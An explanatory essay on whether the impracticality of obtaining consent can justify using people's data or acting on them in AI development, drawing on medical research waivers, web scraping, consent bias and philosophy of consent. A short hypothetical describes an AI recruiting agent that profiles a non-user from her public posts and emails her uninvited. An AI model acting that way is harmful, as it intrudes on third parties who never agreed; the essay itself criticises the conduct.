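# When the impracticality of obtaining consent justifies acting without it in AI development

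## Consent and the argument that it cannot be obtained

Consent is a person's permission for an act that would otherwise wrong them. Surgeons need it before they operate, researchers need it before they experiment on people, and it is one of the grounds on which European law lets companies use personal data. People who build and run AI systems often act on others without consent. A common defence is that asking was impracticable, which means more than inconvenient but less than strictly impossible. Doctors have long relied on this defence to treat patients who arrive unconscious, and medical researchers have used it to study old case notes.

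Hospital records are the most familiar case in AI. *TEDDY* (2026), a model that warns of coming illness in children, was trained on the diagnosis codes in patients' files. The ethics committee at Baylor College of Medicine excused the researchers from asking patients for consent, a decision called a waiver of consent, on the grounds that the data already existed, that the risk was minimal and that "obtaining individual consent was impracticable". An ethics committee, called an institutional review board in the United States, reviews research on people before it starts. Minimal risk means risk no greater than that of ordinary daily life or routine examinations.

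Suppose a woman writes about her divorce on a public forum. Years later, a company's software copies the post, along with billions of others, into the text used to train a language model. This copying is called web scraping. If the post identifies her, it is also personal data, which means information relating to an identifiable person. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) point out in *Can AI be Consentful?* that scraping gives people no notice and so no chance to refuse. The same model can be trained on both scraped text and hospital files. *An Agentic Generative Large Language Model for Treatment Planning of Colorectal Cancer* (2026) describes one trained on clinical notes and on FineWeb and The Pile, two large public collections of text, much of it from the web. The University of Florida's ethics committee waived consent for the hospital's data. The paper's ethics statement does not mention the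 people who wrote the web text.

The last case is hypothetical but ordinary. It involves an AI agent, a system that takes actions such as sending messages with little step-by-step supervision. A recruiter tells the agent to find candidates for a job. The agent finds a chemist's address on an old conference programme, infers from her public posts that she might want to change jobs, and writes to her. She is a non-user, meaning that she neither runs the agent nor gave it its task.

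### What consent does and what makes it valid

Consent releases another person from a duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes it as one person consenting to another's doing a particular thing, under a particular description. The description matters because a patient who agrees to a blood test for a diagnosis has not thereby agreed to let a company train a model on the result.

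Permission counts as consent only if it is informed, free and given by someone able to decide. A. John Simmons, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consent* (1998), adds that the person must intend to consent and that what they consent to must be acceptable, so nobody can bind themselves to slavery. Under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, consent requires "a clear affirmative act" that is specific to a purpose, and people can withdraw it later.

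Pistilli and Trevelin doubt that consent to training a generative model can meet this standard at all. A voice actor who agrees to narrate audiobooks cannot foresee every sentence a model might later speak in that voice, and withdrawing consent does little once the model has been trained on the recordings. If they are right, a developer could fail to get valid consent even from someone it can easily ask. Their argument about withdrawal is strong, but the one about foresight is weaker, because people validly consent to drug trials whose side effects nobody yet knows, and an actor can agree to audiobooks and refuse all other uses.

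### Actual, tacit, presumed and hypothetical consent

Actual consent is permission that somebody really gave. It may be express, like a signature, or tacit, like holding out an arm to a nurse with a needle. On Simmons's definition, silence can be tacit consent only when it amounts to a choice made in a clear situation free of coercion. The woman on the forum was never in such a situation regarding training, so she made no choice about it, though she may have tacitly agreed to strangers reading her post.

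Hospitals appeal to presumed consent in emergencies, as do governments when they take organs from the dead unless the person had objected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two meanings of the phrase. The first is that the person has presumably consented, which is usually false. The second is that the person presumably would have consented if able to decide, which is hypothetical rather than actual consent.

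Simmons distinguishes three kinds of hypothetical consent: what a fully rational person would accept, what a real person would have accepted if pressed, and what a real person would have accepted if able. He thinks only the last justifies anything *by consent*. The other two are arguments that an arrangement is good. A developer who says that any reasonable person would contribute their posts to a useful technology is making that kind of argument, which would be clearer without the word "consent".

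Even hypothetical consent is disputed. *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (Enoch, 2017) sets out two objections to it before defending it. The first is that consent is a power that has an effect only when someone exercises it, so it doesn't matter that someone would have consented, just as people don't get medals for races they would have won. The second is that hypothetical consent may be redundant. Suppose a transfusion is allowable because an unconscious patient would have agreed to it, and she would have agreed because she wants to live. Her wish to live then seems to justify the transfusion by itself.

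Enoch replies with a variation. Two patients lie unconscious and survival would be equally good for both, but one is a Christian Scientist, committed on religious grounds to refusing blood. Treating one surely differs morally from treating the other, and the difference cannot lie in what is good for them. Enoch attributes it to what each would have said and how deeply held the reason is. A man who would refuse only because of a fear of needles that he wishes he didn't have has a much weaker claim. So hypothetical consent has some moral role in protecting people from treatment that conflicts with commitments central to who they are.

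Actual consent also leaves a decision with the person who has the right to make it, which hypothetical consent cannot do. Enoch calls this sovereignty. If his daughter keeps the salt from him for the sake of his health, no deep commitment of his is at stake, but the choice was still his, whatever he would have chosen under other conditions. A footnote in the same article, drawn from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil, gives an example that closely resembles scraping, in which a colleague would happily lend a book if asked but would resent its being borrowed without asking. A writer may feel the same about a model trained on her work, and in that case a correct prediction that she would say yes is a reason to ask her.

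Chwang argues in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent* that consent given after an act can make it permissible just as prior consent can, with emergency research as a leading example. But people can't give this consent if they never find out what was done to them, and people whose posts have been scraped usually don't find out.

### The argument and its gap

In its bare form the argument from impracticality runs:

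1. The act would normally need the consent of the people it affects.
2. Nobody can practicably obtain that consent.
3. The act is valuable.
4. So the act may go ahead without consent.

The conclusion in the fourth line does not follow, because the first three lines support the opposite conclusion, "so the act must not go ahead", at least as well. If the act is allowable only with consent, and nobody can get that consent, then going ahead still wrongs the people affected. The act's value does not settle the matter, because many acts that need consent are valuable. For example, a trial of a promising drug may be so risky that nobody volunteers. Researchers still may not conscript anyone, even though future patients lose out.

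The argument depends largely on what "normally" means in the first line. If it means "always", the prohibition follows. If it allows exceptions, either conclusion is possible until someone says what the exceptions are and why this act is one of them. The difficulty of asking for consent doesn't explain why the act should be an exception.

Some defenders of scraping actually believe that it never needed consent. Small intrusions often don't. A doctor may look at a mole on a patient's cheek from across the desk without permission, and people email strangers every day. But anyone who believes this about scraping rejects premise 1 and so has no use for premise 2. A developer who argues that asking millions of people was impracticable has conceded, at least for the sake of argument, that consent was needed.

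The difficulty of obtaining consent would justify acting without it if five further premises held. The difficulty must be real, the harm must be small, and the people affected must be unlikely to object. They must also get something in place of consent, such as notice, a way to opt out or an independent review. Finally, whoever acts without consent must not have created the difficulty.

Research rules already set conditions for acting without consent. *Waiver of informed consent in clinical research* (Siriwardana, Smyth and colleagues, 2025) compares 14 sets of guidelines for research outside emergencies. All 14 allow a waiver only if the study would be infeasible without one and carries no more than minimal risk, and nine provide for telling participants afterwards. Only Australia's guidelines include a criterion about whether there is reason to think people would have refused. None of the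 criteria in the comparison concerns who made consent hard to get.

*Facilitating the ethical use of health data for the benefit of society*, a paper on electronic health records, is more permissive than any of them. It would let researchers run studies of more than minimal risk without consent where asking is not practicable and the benefits "very significantly outweigh the likely harm". It would not allow this where grievous harm is a significant possibility, except in an overriding emergency. Its examples of people who cannot practicably be asked are those who have died, moved away or failed to return calls and letters. The last group differs from the dead, who cannot answer, because people who ignore calls and letters may be refusing.

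The difficulty of obtaining consent often depends on when someone could have asked for it. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) uses a collection of tissue images that came partly from a tissue bank in Heidelberg, whose patients had consented, and partly from a pathology archive in Mannheim, for which an ethics committee waived consent. *PaReGTA* (2026), a study of health records, used data from the American All of Us programme, where every participant had agreed to research. Asking for consent is possible in medical AI if someone does it while the patient is there. However, Siriwardana and colleagues note that people who consent to join trials tend to be younger and less ill than patients at large, and a model trained only on volunteers could inherit the same skew.

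The argument that consent cannot be obtained is weak for recorded consultations. Van Alstin, in *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*, reported a class action over a transcription tool at Dayton Children's Hospital. The plaintiffs allege that the hospital let the vendor take recordings away to improve its products. Whatever the court decides, the hospital could have asked for consent during the consultations, because the patients were in the room.

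People can also be too quick to assume that an action will do little harm and that those affected would agree to it. Researchers used DNA samples from members of the Havasupai tribe to study the tribe's origins and concluded that its ancestors had crossed from Asia, which contradicted the tribe's own account that it originated in the Grand Canyon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Clinical Research* uses the case to examine whether research can harm people through the information it gives them, even without physical injury.

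In England, researchers trained a model named Foresight on health data from 57 million people after removing personal details. Family doctors objected when they learned of it. Their professional body, the RCGP (2025), complained that the project had used data meant for Covid research, and NHS England paused the work, as Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* reported. The complaint came from doctors rather than patients and was about purpose more than consent. Still, the project's good aim and the removal of personal details had not secured the agreement of the people responsible for the records.

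### The unconscious patient

A patient arrives at an emergency room unconscious and will die without a blood transfusion. Enoch thinks giving her the blood is permissible, perhaps even required, and hardly anyone disagrees. This is the clearest case in which the impossibility of obtaining consent justifies acting without it, and all five missing premises hold here.

An unconscious patient who needs a transfusion cannot consent, and waiting until she can would kill her. *Exceptions to the rule of informed consent for research with an intervention* notes that proxy consent, such as from a relative, is also frequently unavailable when the time for treatment is short. The transfusion carries some risk, but far less than going without it. The doctor has good reason to think she would agree, but would have to reconsider after finding a card in her purse that refused blood. When she wakes, the doctor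 can tell her what happened and she can make the decisions from then on. The doctor also did not cause her unconsciousness. A surgeon who uses a patient's anaesthesia to try an experimental procedure on him also faces someone who cannot answer, but commits a gross wrong because he could have asked that morning.

Emergency treatment without consent is also justified in large part because it benefits the patient who wasn't asked. Emergency research involves unconscious patients too, but a trial serves future patients and only sometimes the one enrolled. Investigators typically owe enrolled patients more in return, and seek consent from the patient or a relative as soon as they can.

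In the children's hospital case, there is almost no link between the patients whose records are used and those who benefit, since later patients stand to gain most. The work is also not urgent, and many of the families could presumably answer a letter asking for consent. However, the risk is low, and a committee reviewed the study as an outside check. *TEDDY* releases neither the records nor the trained model.

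Acting without consent is harder to justify in the case of the woman on the forum. She is awake and able to decide, so Enoch's concern for sovereignty applies to her in full, as it does not to someone unconscious. The developer also cannot learn her wishes by looking for a card in her purse. It decides for millions of writers at once, and it cannot tell which of them would object as deeply as the Christian Scientist does. Agreement from most of them would be weak support. Simmons observes in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy that a majority's authority over a person seems to depend on that person having first consented to it.

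In the chemist's case, little prevents the agent from seeking consent, because it has her address and could ask in its first message. It cannot ask permission to contact her without contacting her, so impracticality excuses at most one short email. It does not excuse the profile the agent compiled beforehand or any message it sends after she fails to reply.

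## What counts as impracticable

A federal regulation lets American ethics committees waive consent only for research that "could not practicably be carried out" without a waiver. The regulation does not define "practicably", so researchers have had to learn its meaning from the government's advisers and from the regulator's letters to universities.

In 2008, SACHRP, which advises the US health department (HHS) on research with human subjects, proposed defining "practicable" in the usual way, as feasible, capable of being put into practice, and capable of being accomplished "with available means or resources". It pointed out that the regulation concerns whether the research is practicable, not whether asking for consent is.

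Suppose a doctor wants to use archived patient records to find out whether a blood pressure drug damages the kidneys, and half the patients have died. She cannot get consent from those patients, but if the records of the living would answer her question just as well, the research is practicable with consent and she does not qualify for a waiver. A psychologist who studies whether people cheat when they believe nobody is watching could ask every participant for consent, but explaining the study would change their behavior and invalidate the results.

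SACHRP accepted this kind of spoiled result as a reason to find research impracticable. It also accepted cases where a study needs so many records that using only those of consenting patients would skew its conclusions, or where too many patients may have moved or died. Other reasons concern harm from asking for consent. If a hospital has removed patients' names from its data, researchers would have to link the names back to the records to write to them, which puts privacy at risk. A letter about an old illness may also upset the family that opens it.

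Researchers can also give a scientific and ethical reason why people who are able to consent could not be studied instead. Committees have good cause to press them on this, because SACHRP judges practicability by the aims in the study's protocol. If a researcher's stated aim is to describe *every* patient in a region, for example, a single refusal makes that aim impossible to meet.

SACHRP says practicability should not depend "solely" on convenience, cost or speed, which allows them some weight, as does the definition's mention of available resources. Writing to 20,000 patients may be routine for a drug company but beyond a doctoral student's means, so whether the same study is practicable could depend on who runs it.

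OHRP (2002), the office that oversees research under the regulation, told Jefferson Medical College that "mere inconvenience in contacting individuals" does not make consent impracticable. This was general guidance at the end of a letter about a trial in patients with acute lung injury. Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi quotes two earlier OHRP letters in its advice to researchers. In 2000 an investigator had argued that too few people enrolled when he had to include every required element of consent, and OHRP doubted that this was an ethical justification. In 2001 OHRP considered a study that gathered data on children in an emergency room and interviewed families later, and concluded that the researchers, who were going to speak to the families anyway, could have asked for the parents' permission at least for the interviews.

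The letter of 2000 does not conflict with SACHRP's list. Both concern people missing from a study, but a small sample is a different problem from a skewed one. Researchers with too few volunteers can usually keep recruiting, although this takes more time and money. If the sickest patients never enrol, recruiting for longer only adds more of the healthier patients.

### Four meanings of "impractical"

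In *When is it impractical to ask informed consent?*, Laurijssen, van der Graaf and colleagues (2022) screened 2,329 articles and reviewed 42 of them to find out what researchers mean by "impractical." They found four meanings: asking for consent demands too much of the researchers, invalidates the results, harms the participant, or is meaningless to the participant.

Sixteen of the articles used the first meaning. They mentioned huge samples, missing contact details and patients who had moved or died, but none gave a number above which there are too many people to ask. In one study that the review cites, ethics committees wanted an absolute standard for this, while researchers wanted one relative to their project's resources.

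The examples of harm came from tissue banks and research on childbirth. Tissue donors may feel that being approached again violates their privacy. A study of a rare complication in labour would have to ask many women for consent in advance, frightening them about something that will happen to very few.

Asking for consent is meaningless when the person cannot understand the question, as with an unconscious patient. Some authors extended this reasoning to tissue banks, because nobody can tell donors what future researchers will do with the samples. Others applied it to trials that assign whole communities to a treatment. If a town adds fluoride to its water as part of a trial, a resident who refuses to take part still drinks the water.

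Sources disagree about whether seeking consent is impracticable when it would make the results invalid. In one Dutch cohort that the review describes, older women and severely ill patients tended not to answer when researchers asked to use their data. SACHRP would accept such a bias as a reason to call the research impracticable if it skewed the conclusions. Laurijssen and colleagues disagree. Social value is usually a separate condition for a waiver, and they argue that each condition needs its own meaning. On their view, if a hospital writes to all its former patients and only the healthy reply, asking was practicable, because the hospital did it. The bias makes the findings less valuable, which is a matter of social value.

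This disagreement can decide whether a study gets its waiver. The hospital has met the practicability condition on SACHRP's view, but not on the other view. If the committee takes the other view, it has to consider whether the study is still worth running with only the patients who consented.

SACHRP's reading of the American rule is better, because a study that sets out to measure a death rate and gets it badly wrong has not been carried out in any useful sense. But Laurijssen and colleagues have found a weakness in this reading. If bias counts as impracticability, a study's scientific value can satisfy two conditions at once, and a researcher who could easily ask people for consent may never have to. The best protection is to require good evidence of the bias.

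### How guidelines word the condition

The guidelines that Siriwardana and colleagues compared broadly agree that inconvenience is not enough, but they differ on what exactly has to be impracticable.

| Guideline | Wording | What has to be impracticable |
|---|---|---|
| CIOMS, international (2016) | Research "would not be feasible or practicable to carry out" | The research |
| Australia (2018) | "impracticable to obtain consent" | The asking |
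| Malawi (2007) | As CIOMS, and "obtaining informed consent is not practicable" | Both |
| Canada (2018) | "impossible or impracticable to carry out the research question properly" | Answering the question properly |
| Japan (2017) | Research difficult to implement, or its value "significantly undermined" | The research, unless its value would suffer badly |
| United Kingdom (2014 draft) | "a disproportionate burden in terms of time and resources" | The asking, judged by its burden |

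CIOMS is an international council of medical science organisations. The American, Singaporean, Malaysian, Philippine, Indian, Ethiopian and Ugandan texts are worded similarly to its text, though India's also requires the waiver to be scientifically justified. The EU's rule covers only drug trials that assign treatments to groups.

The hospital that hears back only from healthy patients would struggle to justify going without consent under the Australian and Malawian wording, because it was able to ask for it. It would have a good case in Canada, where the research has to answer its question properly, and in Japan, where a serious loss of value is a separate ground. The Japanese wording also avoids the dispute between SACHRP and Laurijssen and colleagues, since a committee can take bias into account without calling it impracticability. The British draft gives the most room to researchers who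 cite cost as their reason.

*Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures* (de Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues, 2023) describes a Dutch code of conduct that is more exact about bias. Under the code, researchers need not ask for consent if asking would produce a low or selective response that they cannot correct for, but they must still leave out patients who have objected. The requirement about correction is sensible because statistical methods can sometimes correct the bias.

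### How asking can spoil a result

Suppose a hospital wants to know how many of its 1,000 stroke patients die. Nurses ask for consent, 500 patients agree, and 35 of those die. The other 500 never enrol, many because they are too ill to talk or die before a nurse arrives. Of these 500, 115 die.

| | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolled | 500 | 35 | 7% |
| Not enrolled | 500 | 115 | 23% |
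| All patients | 1,000 | 150 | 15% |

A study of the consenting patients finds a rate of 7%, which is less than half the true rate. This error is called consent bias. A bigger study would not help, because if 10,000 patients behaved the same way, the hospital would get the same wrong answer with more confidence.

Now suppose the hospital also knows how severe the strokes were. Of the 1,000 patients, 400 had severe strokes and 600 had mild ones. Only 40 of the severe cases enrolled, and 12 of them died, which is 30%. Of the 460 mild cases who enrolled, 23 died, which is 5%. The researchers can now weight each group by its true share of all patients:

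0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 5% = 15%

They have recovered the right answer without using the individual records of anyone who did not consent. They needed only a count of the severe and mild strokes among those people.

The correction works because, in this example, severe patients who enrolled died as often as severe patients who did not. That may not be true in practice. If the worst cases die within hours, the severe patients who survive long enough to sign a form will be the stronger ones. Suppose only 8 of the 40 severe patients who enrolled died, along with 27 of the 460 mild ones. The total is still 35, but the same calculation now gives about 11.5%. This is closer to the true rate than 7% but still too low, and researchers could not detect the error from the enrolled patients' records.

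Bias also depends on what a study measures. Many medical studies look for a link between two things, and a skewed sample can still give an unbiased estimate of that link. *NHS national data opt-outs* simulates 10 million people, of whom 10% have anxiety and 1% have a rare cancer, with no connection between the two. If only one of the conditions affects whether people opt out, the estimate stays unbiased but becomes less precise. If both do, the data may show a link between anxiety and cancer that does not exist. So a researcher has to show that people who refuse differ in a way that affects the answer to the study's question.

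### The Canadian stroke registry

The Registry of the Canadian Stroke Network resembled the invented hospital. It collected data on stroke patients at hospitals across Canada, where research nurses asked them for consent. Tu and colleagues argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2004 that consent had proved impracticable for the registry, because the patients who enrolled were not typical of the rest.

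In *Variation in recruitment across sites in a consent-based clinical data registry*, Willison, Kapral and colleagues (2006), several of whom had worked on the earlier article, investigated what had gone wrong. In the second half of 2002, nurses approached 70% of eligible patients and enrolled 72% of those, so the registry captured about half of those eligible. Most of the losses were logistical. Some patients died or went home before a nurse could reach them, and in many cases nurses failed to make contact after more than three attempts.

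Of the patients whom nurses approached, 17% refused. Another 8% could not communicate and had no relative available to decide for them, and 3% (or their relatives) spoke neither English nor French as a first language. About 12% of all eligible patients therefore refused. This matters for the argument from impracticality because "did not consent" covers both people who refused and people whom nobody asked. A committee could have waived consent for patients who were out of reach or unable to answer while still respecting every refusal, and the registry would then have covered about 88% of eligible patients.

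The differences between hospitals also suggest that some of the difficulty was avoidable. Refusal rates ranged from 5% at one site to 75% at another. Patients' concern about their records is unlikely to vary that much between Canadian hospitals, and Willison and colleagues attribute the variation to uneven recruitment. At the five sites where the emergency department helped, for instance by telling the nurses about new patients, the nurses approached about 80% of patients, compared with 67% at the other sites. Some hospitals also imposed restrictions that neither the law nor their ethics committees required.

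At hospitals with many stroke patients, the registry's staff also reached a larger share by trying to recruit a random selection instead of everyone. This is a good answer to researchers who say they have too many people to ask. A random sample of 2,000 patients can often measure a death rate well enough, and 2,000 people are much easier to find than 50,000. However, the people who reply may still differ from those who don't.

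Canadian guidance from 2005 let committees count the risk of bias from patients who could not be contacted as a reason to waive consent. Willison and colleagues worried that this would become a "trump card" over privacy, although their own registry had suffered from that bias. A 2004 Ontario law eventually resolved the registry's problem by allowing it and certain other registries to receive health information without consent.

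### How much evidence of bias is enough

Researchers disagree about how often consent bias does serious damage. Rothstein and Shoben (2013), in *Does Consent Bias Research?*, concluded that people exaggerate the problem, that ordinary statistical methods can usually account for it, and that any remaining bias is reasonable to accept for the sake of ethical research. The Canadian follow-up provides some support for this view. It cites registries connected with the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota where more than 95% of patients consented, and a comparison of 91 British clinical databases in which those that required consent were about as complete as those that did not.

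In *Waiving the consent requirement to mitigate bias in observational precision medicine research*, Song (2024) disagrees with Rothstein and Shoben and would allow waivers for some studies of existing records, provided that researchers protect the data properly. Critics of Rothstein and Shoben have pointed out that the size and even the direction of the bias vary from study to study, which makes it hard to correct. Song adds that requiring consent can be unfair. If poor patients or ethnic minorities are less likely to trust researchers and sign a form, a rule meant to protect them ends up excluding them, and the resulting treatments may suit them less well.

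Asking for consent can skew who is included. De Man and colleagues reviewed 15 studies of consent to the reuse of health records. Where people had to opt in, those who did were more likely to be men and tended to have more education and higher incomes than those who did not.

*In Defence of informed consent for health record research* (Ploug, 2020) replies that differences like these do not establish bias, for the reason the anxiety simulation shows. Before bias can count heavily against consent, Ploug wants researchers to prove that it is widespread, or especially likely in their own project, and that the resulting errors would probably reach patients and do significant harm. It is fair to ask for proof about the particular project. The demand for proof of harm is severe, since few people can predict what doctors will do with a finding that does not exist yet. But a researcher who cannot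 say how an error would matter also weakens the claim that the study is valuable.

### The four meanings applied to AI training data

The claim that asking for consent is too demanding has some force for text from the web, since nobody can find the author of an anonymous post on a forum that closed ten years ago. The claim is much weaker for sites that still exist and can message their members, and weaker still for publishers. Having a large number of people to ask mostly makes asking slow and expensive, and under SACHRP's test, time and expense alone do not make consent impracticable.

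Developers can respect refusals at scale. Many websites carry a robots.txt file, which tells automated crawlers what they may copy. The developers of *Apertus* (2025), an openly released language model, removed material from sites that had blocked popular AI crawlers, including material that others had collected before the block. Respecting a refusal is easier than getting permission, but the refusal may come from the platform rather than the writer. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) examined websites in five European countries and found that a dominant platform's default setting produced most of the opt-outs among the Czech and Slovak sites. A writer who posts on such a platform may not know whether it has refused on her behalf.

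Asking could also do harm. To contact the woman who wrote about her divorce under a pseudonym, a developer would first have to find out who she is, and the request would not justify that intrusion. This is a good reason not to track her down, but it hardly rules out asking through the forum, which can message her account without revealing her name to anyone.

If people cannot understand what they would be agreeing to, that is at least as good a reason to leave their work out of training as to use it without consent. Some developers might still use Pistilli and Trevelin's argument about foresight to call consent to training meaningless, which resembles the argument about tissue banks. Writers also differ from the residents who have to drink the town's water, because a developer can leave out one person's text and train the model on the rest.

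Non-response bias can support only the remaining meaning of "impracticable", that the results would be invalid, and how strongly it does so depends on what the model is for. A model that predicts illness from hospital records is very close to the stroke example. The model that warns of coming illness in children has to work for families who ignore letters from hospitals as well as those who answer them. If the parents of very sick children reply less often, a model trained on the others may underestimate the danger. This argument is sound in form, but the developers would still have to show that the bias was likely and that they could not correct for it.

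A general language model does not estimate a figure for a population, so missing text cannot bias an estimate such as the 15%, but it may still make the model worse at some tasks. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training small language models that differed only in their data. Leaving out sites that blocked AI crawlers removed 8% of the text. The model trained on the rest averaged 42.8% on ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, against 42.5% for the model trained on everything. Also removing more than a thousand news publishers made almost no difference. However, the models trained without the blocked sites were worse at resisting false statements and at handling facts from tables and lists, and leaving out medical sites caused a noticeable loss of medical knowledge.

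These results are evidence against the claim that respecting refusals ruins a general model, but they do not show what would happen if developers needed everyone's permission. In an Australian study that de Man and colleagues include, 21% of parents let researchers link their children's vaccination and hospital records when they had to opt in, compared with 95.6% when they had to opt out. A web corpus limited to people who had said yes might be tiny. The experiment's training data also still contained some refused material, because other sites had republished it. The share of documents that matched passages from the *New York Times* website fell only from 0.354% to 0.267%.

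Even a large loss of text would mostly resemble the case of the trial that could not find enough volunteers, which OHRP did not consider a good reason to go without consent. Bias would be a better argument if the missing text came mainly from one group, such as speakers of a minority language, because the model would then serve that group badly. The medical gap that Fan and colleagues found adds little to the case for impracticality, because it came largely from leaving out major publishers, and a developer can ask those publishers for permission.

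## Why difficulty in asking could change what is permitted

A researcher who has shown that obtaining consent is impracticable still has to explain why that matters, because patients have the same claim over their records whether or not the hospital has their current addresses.

Suppose a man takes a ladder from his neighbour's garden to rescue a child trapped in a burning house. The neighbour is away, but he would be justified even if she were at home and refused, because a child's life matters far more than her control over a ladder. A week later he wants the ladder to clear his gutters before a storm. If she is at home, he has to ask, and if she refuses, he has to manage without it. If he cannot reach her, many people would say he may borrow it, as long as he looks after it and tells her when she gets back. In this second case, her absence seems to change what he may do, even though she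 still owns the ladder.

### The absolute rule

On the strictest view, difficulty in asking never changes what is permitted. In 1947 the judges who had tried Nazi doctors at Nuremberg for experiments on prisoners set out a code for research. Its first principle is that voluntary consent is "absolutely essential". *When and Why Is Research without Consent Permissible?* (Gelinas, Wertheimer and Miller, 2016) quotes this principle as perhaps the clearest statement of the view that research on competent adults needs valid consent. The paper also cites a United Nations covenant that forbids medical or scientific experiments on anyone without free consent.

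An absolute requirement for consent is hard to abuse because researchers who want to go ahead never get to judge whether their own reasons for not asking are good enough. The Nuremberg judges had just seen what doctors could justify to themselves. But the rule also forbids trials of emergency treatments on unconscious patients, so doctors must treat the next patient by guesswork. If it also covers records, it forbids a study of old case notes that would harm nobody.

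A defender could limit the rule to experiments on people's bodies. This is more plausible, and it fits the crimes that led to the code. But the narrower rule doesn't cover hospital records or web text, so some other principle would have to settle whether a developer needed consent to use them.

### Minor infringements and large benefits

Gelinas and colleagues reject the absolute reading. They argue that when consent is impracticable to obtain, research without it is permissible if it infringes no right of the participants, or if it infringes a right in a minor way and its expected social value outweighs the infringement. Philosophers use "infringe" to mean acting against a right, with or without a good enough reason.

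It is puzzling that impracticality matters at all when no right is at stake. If patients have no right to control a count of how many of them had a fever, researchers wrong nobody by making the count without asking, however easy it would have been to ask. The most likely explanation is that there can be good reasons to ask people who have no right to be asked. Asking is considerate, helps to keep patients' trust, and can bring up objections that the researchers had not thought of. These reasons are fairly easy to outweigh, so a moderate amount of trouble and expense should be enough.

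When a right is at stake, impracticality matters because it rules out the better alternative of asking. Researchers who could get the same benefit by asking have no excuse for infringing even a minor right. If asking is impractical, they must choose between infringing the right and giving up the benefit, but the difficulty doesn't make the study more valuable or the infringement smaller. Trouble and expense should count for much less in these studies than in those where no right is at stake, so a committee that applies one standard of impracticality to every study will be too strict with some or too lax with others.

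None of this explains why clean gutters seem to justify borrowing the neighbour's ladder when she is away but not when she has said no, since the benefit is the same in both cases. One difference is that the man knows she minds if she has refused, but he doesn't know that if she is merely away. The other is that if he takes the ladder after she refuses, he overrules a decision that was hers to make, which wrongs her even if he returns the ladder undamaged.

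The impracticality of asking matters only in a middle range of cases. When a child's life is at stake, someone may act even against a refusal, so he doesn't need the excuse that asking was impractical. When the act is a grave wrong, such as an experimental operation on a patient who could have been asked that morning, the lack of a refusal does not justify it. In between are acts that are permissible unless somebody has refused. A developer that removes people's text when they object, but does not ask them beforehand, has placed its own project in this range. It must then treat any sign of refusal as decisive, and it may not avoid learning of refusals by declining to look for them.

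### Crossing a boundary and paying afterwards

The philosopher Robert Nozick thought that individual rights strictly limit what others may do, so he might have been expected to side with the absolutists. *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) describes those rights as a boundary around each person, which others may cross with that person's consent. Nozick then considers a system in which anyone may cross a boundary without consent if they compensate the person afterwards.

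Nozick finds several faults in a rule that lets people cross someone's boundaries without consent as long as they pay full compensation. One is that whoever crosses keeps the whole gain, because full compensation, as he defines it, leaves the other person exactly as well off as if nothing had happened. In an ordinary sale, the two sides would have split the gain. Nozick calls the price they would have agreed on "market compensation", and it is usually higher. However, the best way to find out that price is to negotiate.

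Another fault of allowing any act as long as the victim is compensated is that it makes people afraid. A man who hears that someone broke an arm in a fall and collected $2,000 may think that was a fair exchange. But if a stranger tells him, "I may break your arm in the next month, and I'll pay you $2,000 if I do," he will spend the month afraid. He won't be afraid if the stranger says he may borrow his car and compensate him for it. Nozick concludes that there is a public interest in forbidding acts that people dread even when they know they will be fully compensated, because nobody compensates all the people who were afraid but were never harmed. He adds that such a system uses people as means, that it exposes their plans to arbitrary disruption, that some injuries are beyond compensation, and that the person who commits the act may be unable to pay.

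Nozick stops short of forbidding every crossing without prior consent, though his argument so far may seem to require it. His reason is that something "other than the victim's refusing to agree" may prevent people from getting consent. The person may be temporarily out of reach, or the actor may know that the act will affect somebody but be unable to find out whom. In other cases an agreement is possible but very expensive. The person might be spending six months in a monastery under a vow of silence, or the actor might have to survey a whole population to find the one person affected.

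Nozick sees no good reason to treat the impossible differently from the very expensive, because in both cases insisting on consent means giving up the benefits of the act. He asks whether finding someone would be impossible or just extremely expensive if it used up the entire national income of the United States. He is more relaxed about this than the American regulators, who try to keep expense from deciding the matter, but he is stricter in other ways. He thinks crossing someone's boundaries without consent is permissible only if consent was impossible or very expensive to negotiate, and that this alone is not enough. The act must also not be one that people dread, it must bring more than a small gain in efficiency, and the person must be compensated, which the waiver rules generally do not require.

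He admits that he has no precise principle for the rest. He writes that saying the benefits must be "great enough" helps little without some social mechanism for deciding when they are. Medicine has ethics committees for this, but a company that scrapes the web usually makes the decision itself, at least at first.

The woman who wrote about her divorce on a forum is a difficult case for Nozick's theory. Few people dread scraping as they dread assault, and most posts are more like the borrowed car. But Nozick notes that people may also fear humiliation or embarrassment, whatever compensation they expect, and a person who knows that companies may copy anything she writes may decide not to ask strangers for advice about her marriage. His point about dividing the gains applies more widely, because even if scraping leaves every writer exactly as well off as before, the developer keeps all the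 gains, including any share the writers might have bargained for.

### Rules that require permission and rules that require payment

*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) gave lawyers a way to describe this choice. When a property rule protects something, anyone who wants it must buy it at a price the holder accepts, so the holder has a veto. Under a liability rule, others may take or destroy it if they pay a price set by someone else, such as a court. A house can have both kinds of protection. A private buyer needs the owner's agreement, but the government can take the house for a road and pay what officials think it is worth.

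Calabresi and Melamed explain the need for liability rules with an invented tract, Guidacres, divided among 1,000 owners. A neighbouring town wants it for a park. The town's 100,000 citizens would pay $100 each on average, or $10 million in total. The owners value their parcels at $8,000 each, or $8 million in total, so a sale could benefit everyone, with $2 million to share. But the town needs every parcel, and each owner has a reason to hold out for a bigger share. If enough of them do, the total price rises above $10 million and the town doesn't get its park. A court can prevent this by setting the price.

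The park needs every parcel, but a developer can train a language model without any particular writer's posts, so no single writer can block the project to demand a higher payment. That leaves the difficulty of finding writers and dealing with them, which is a weaker reason for taking away their veto.

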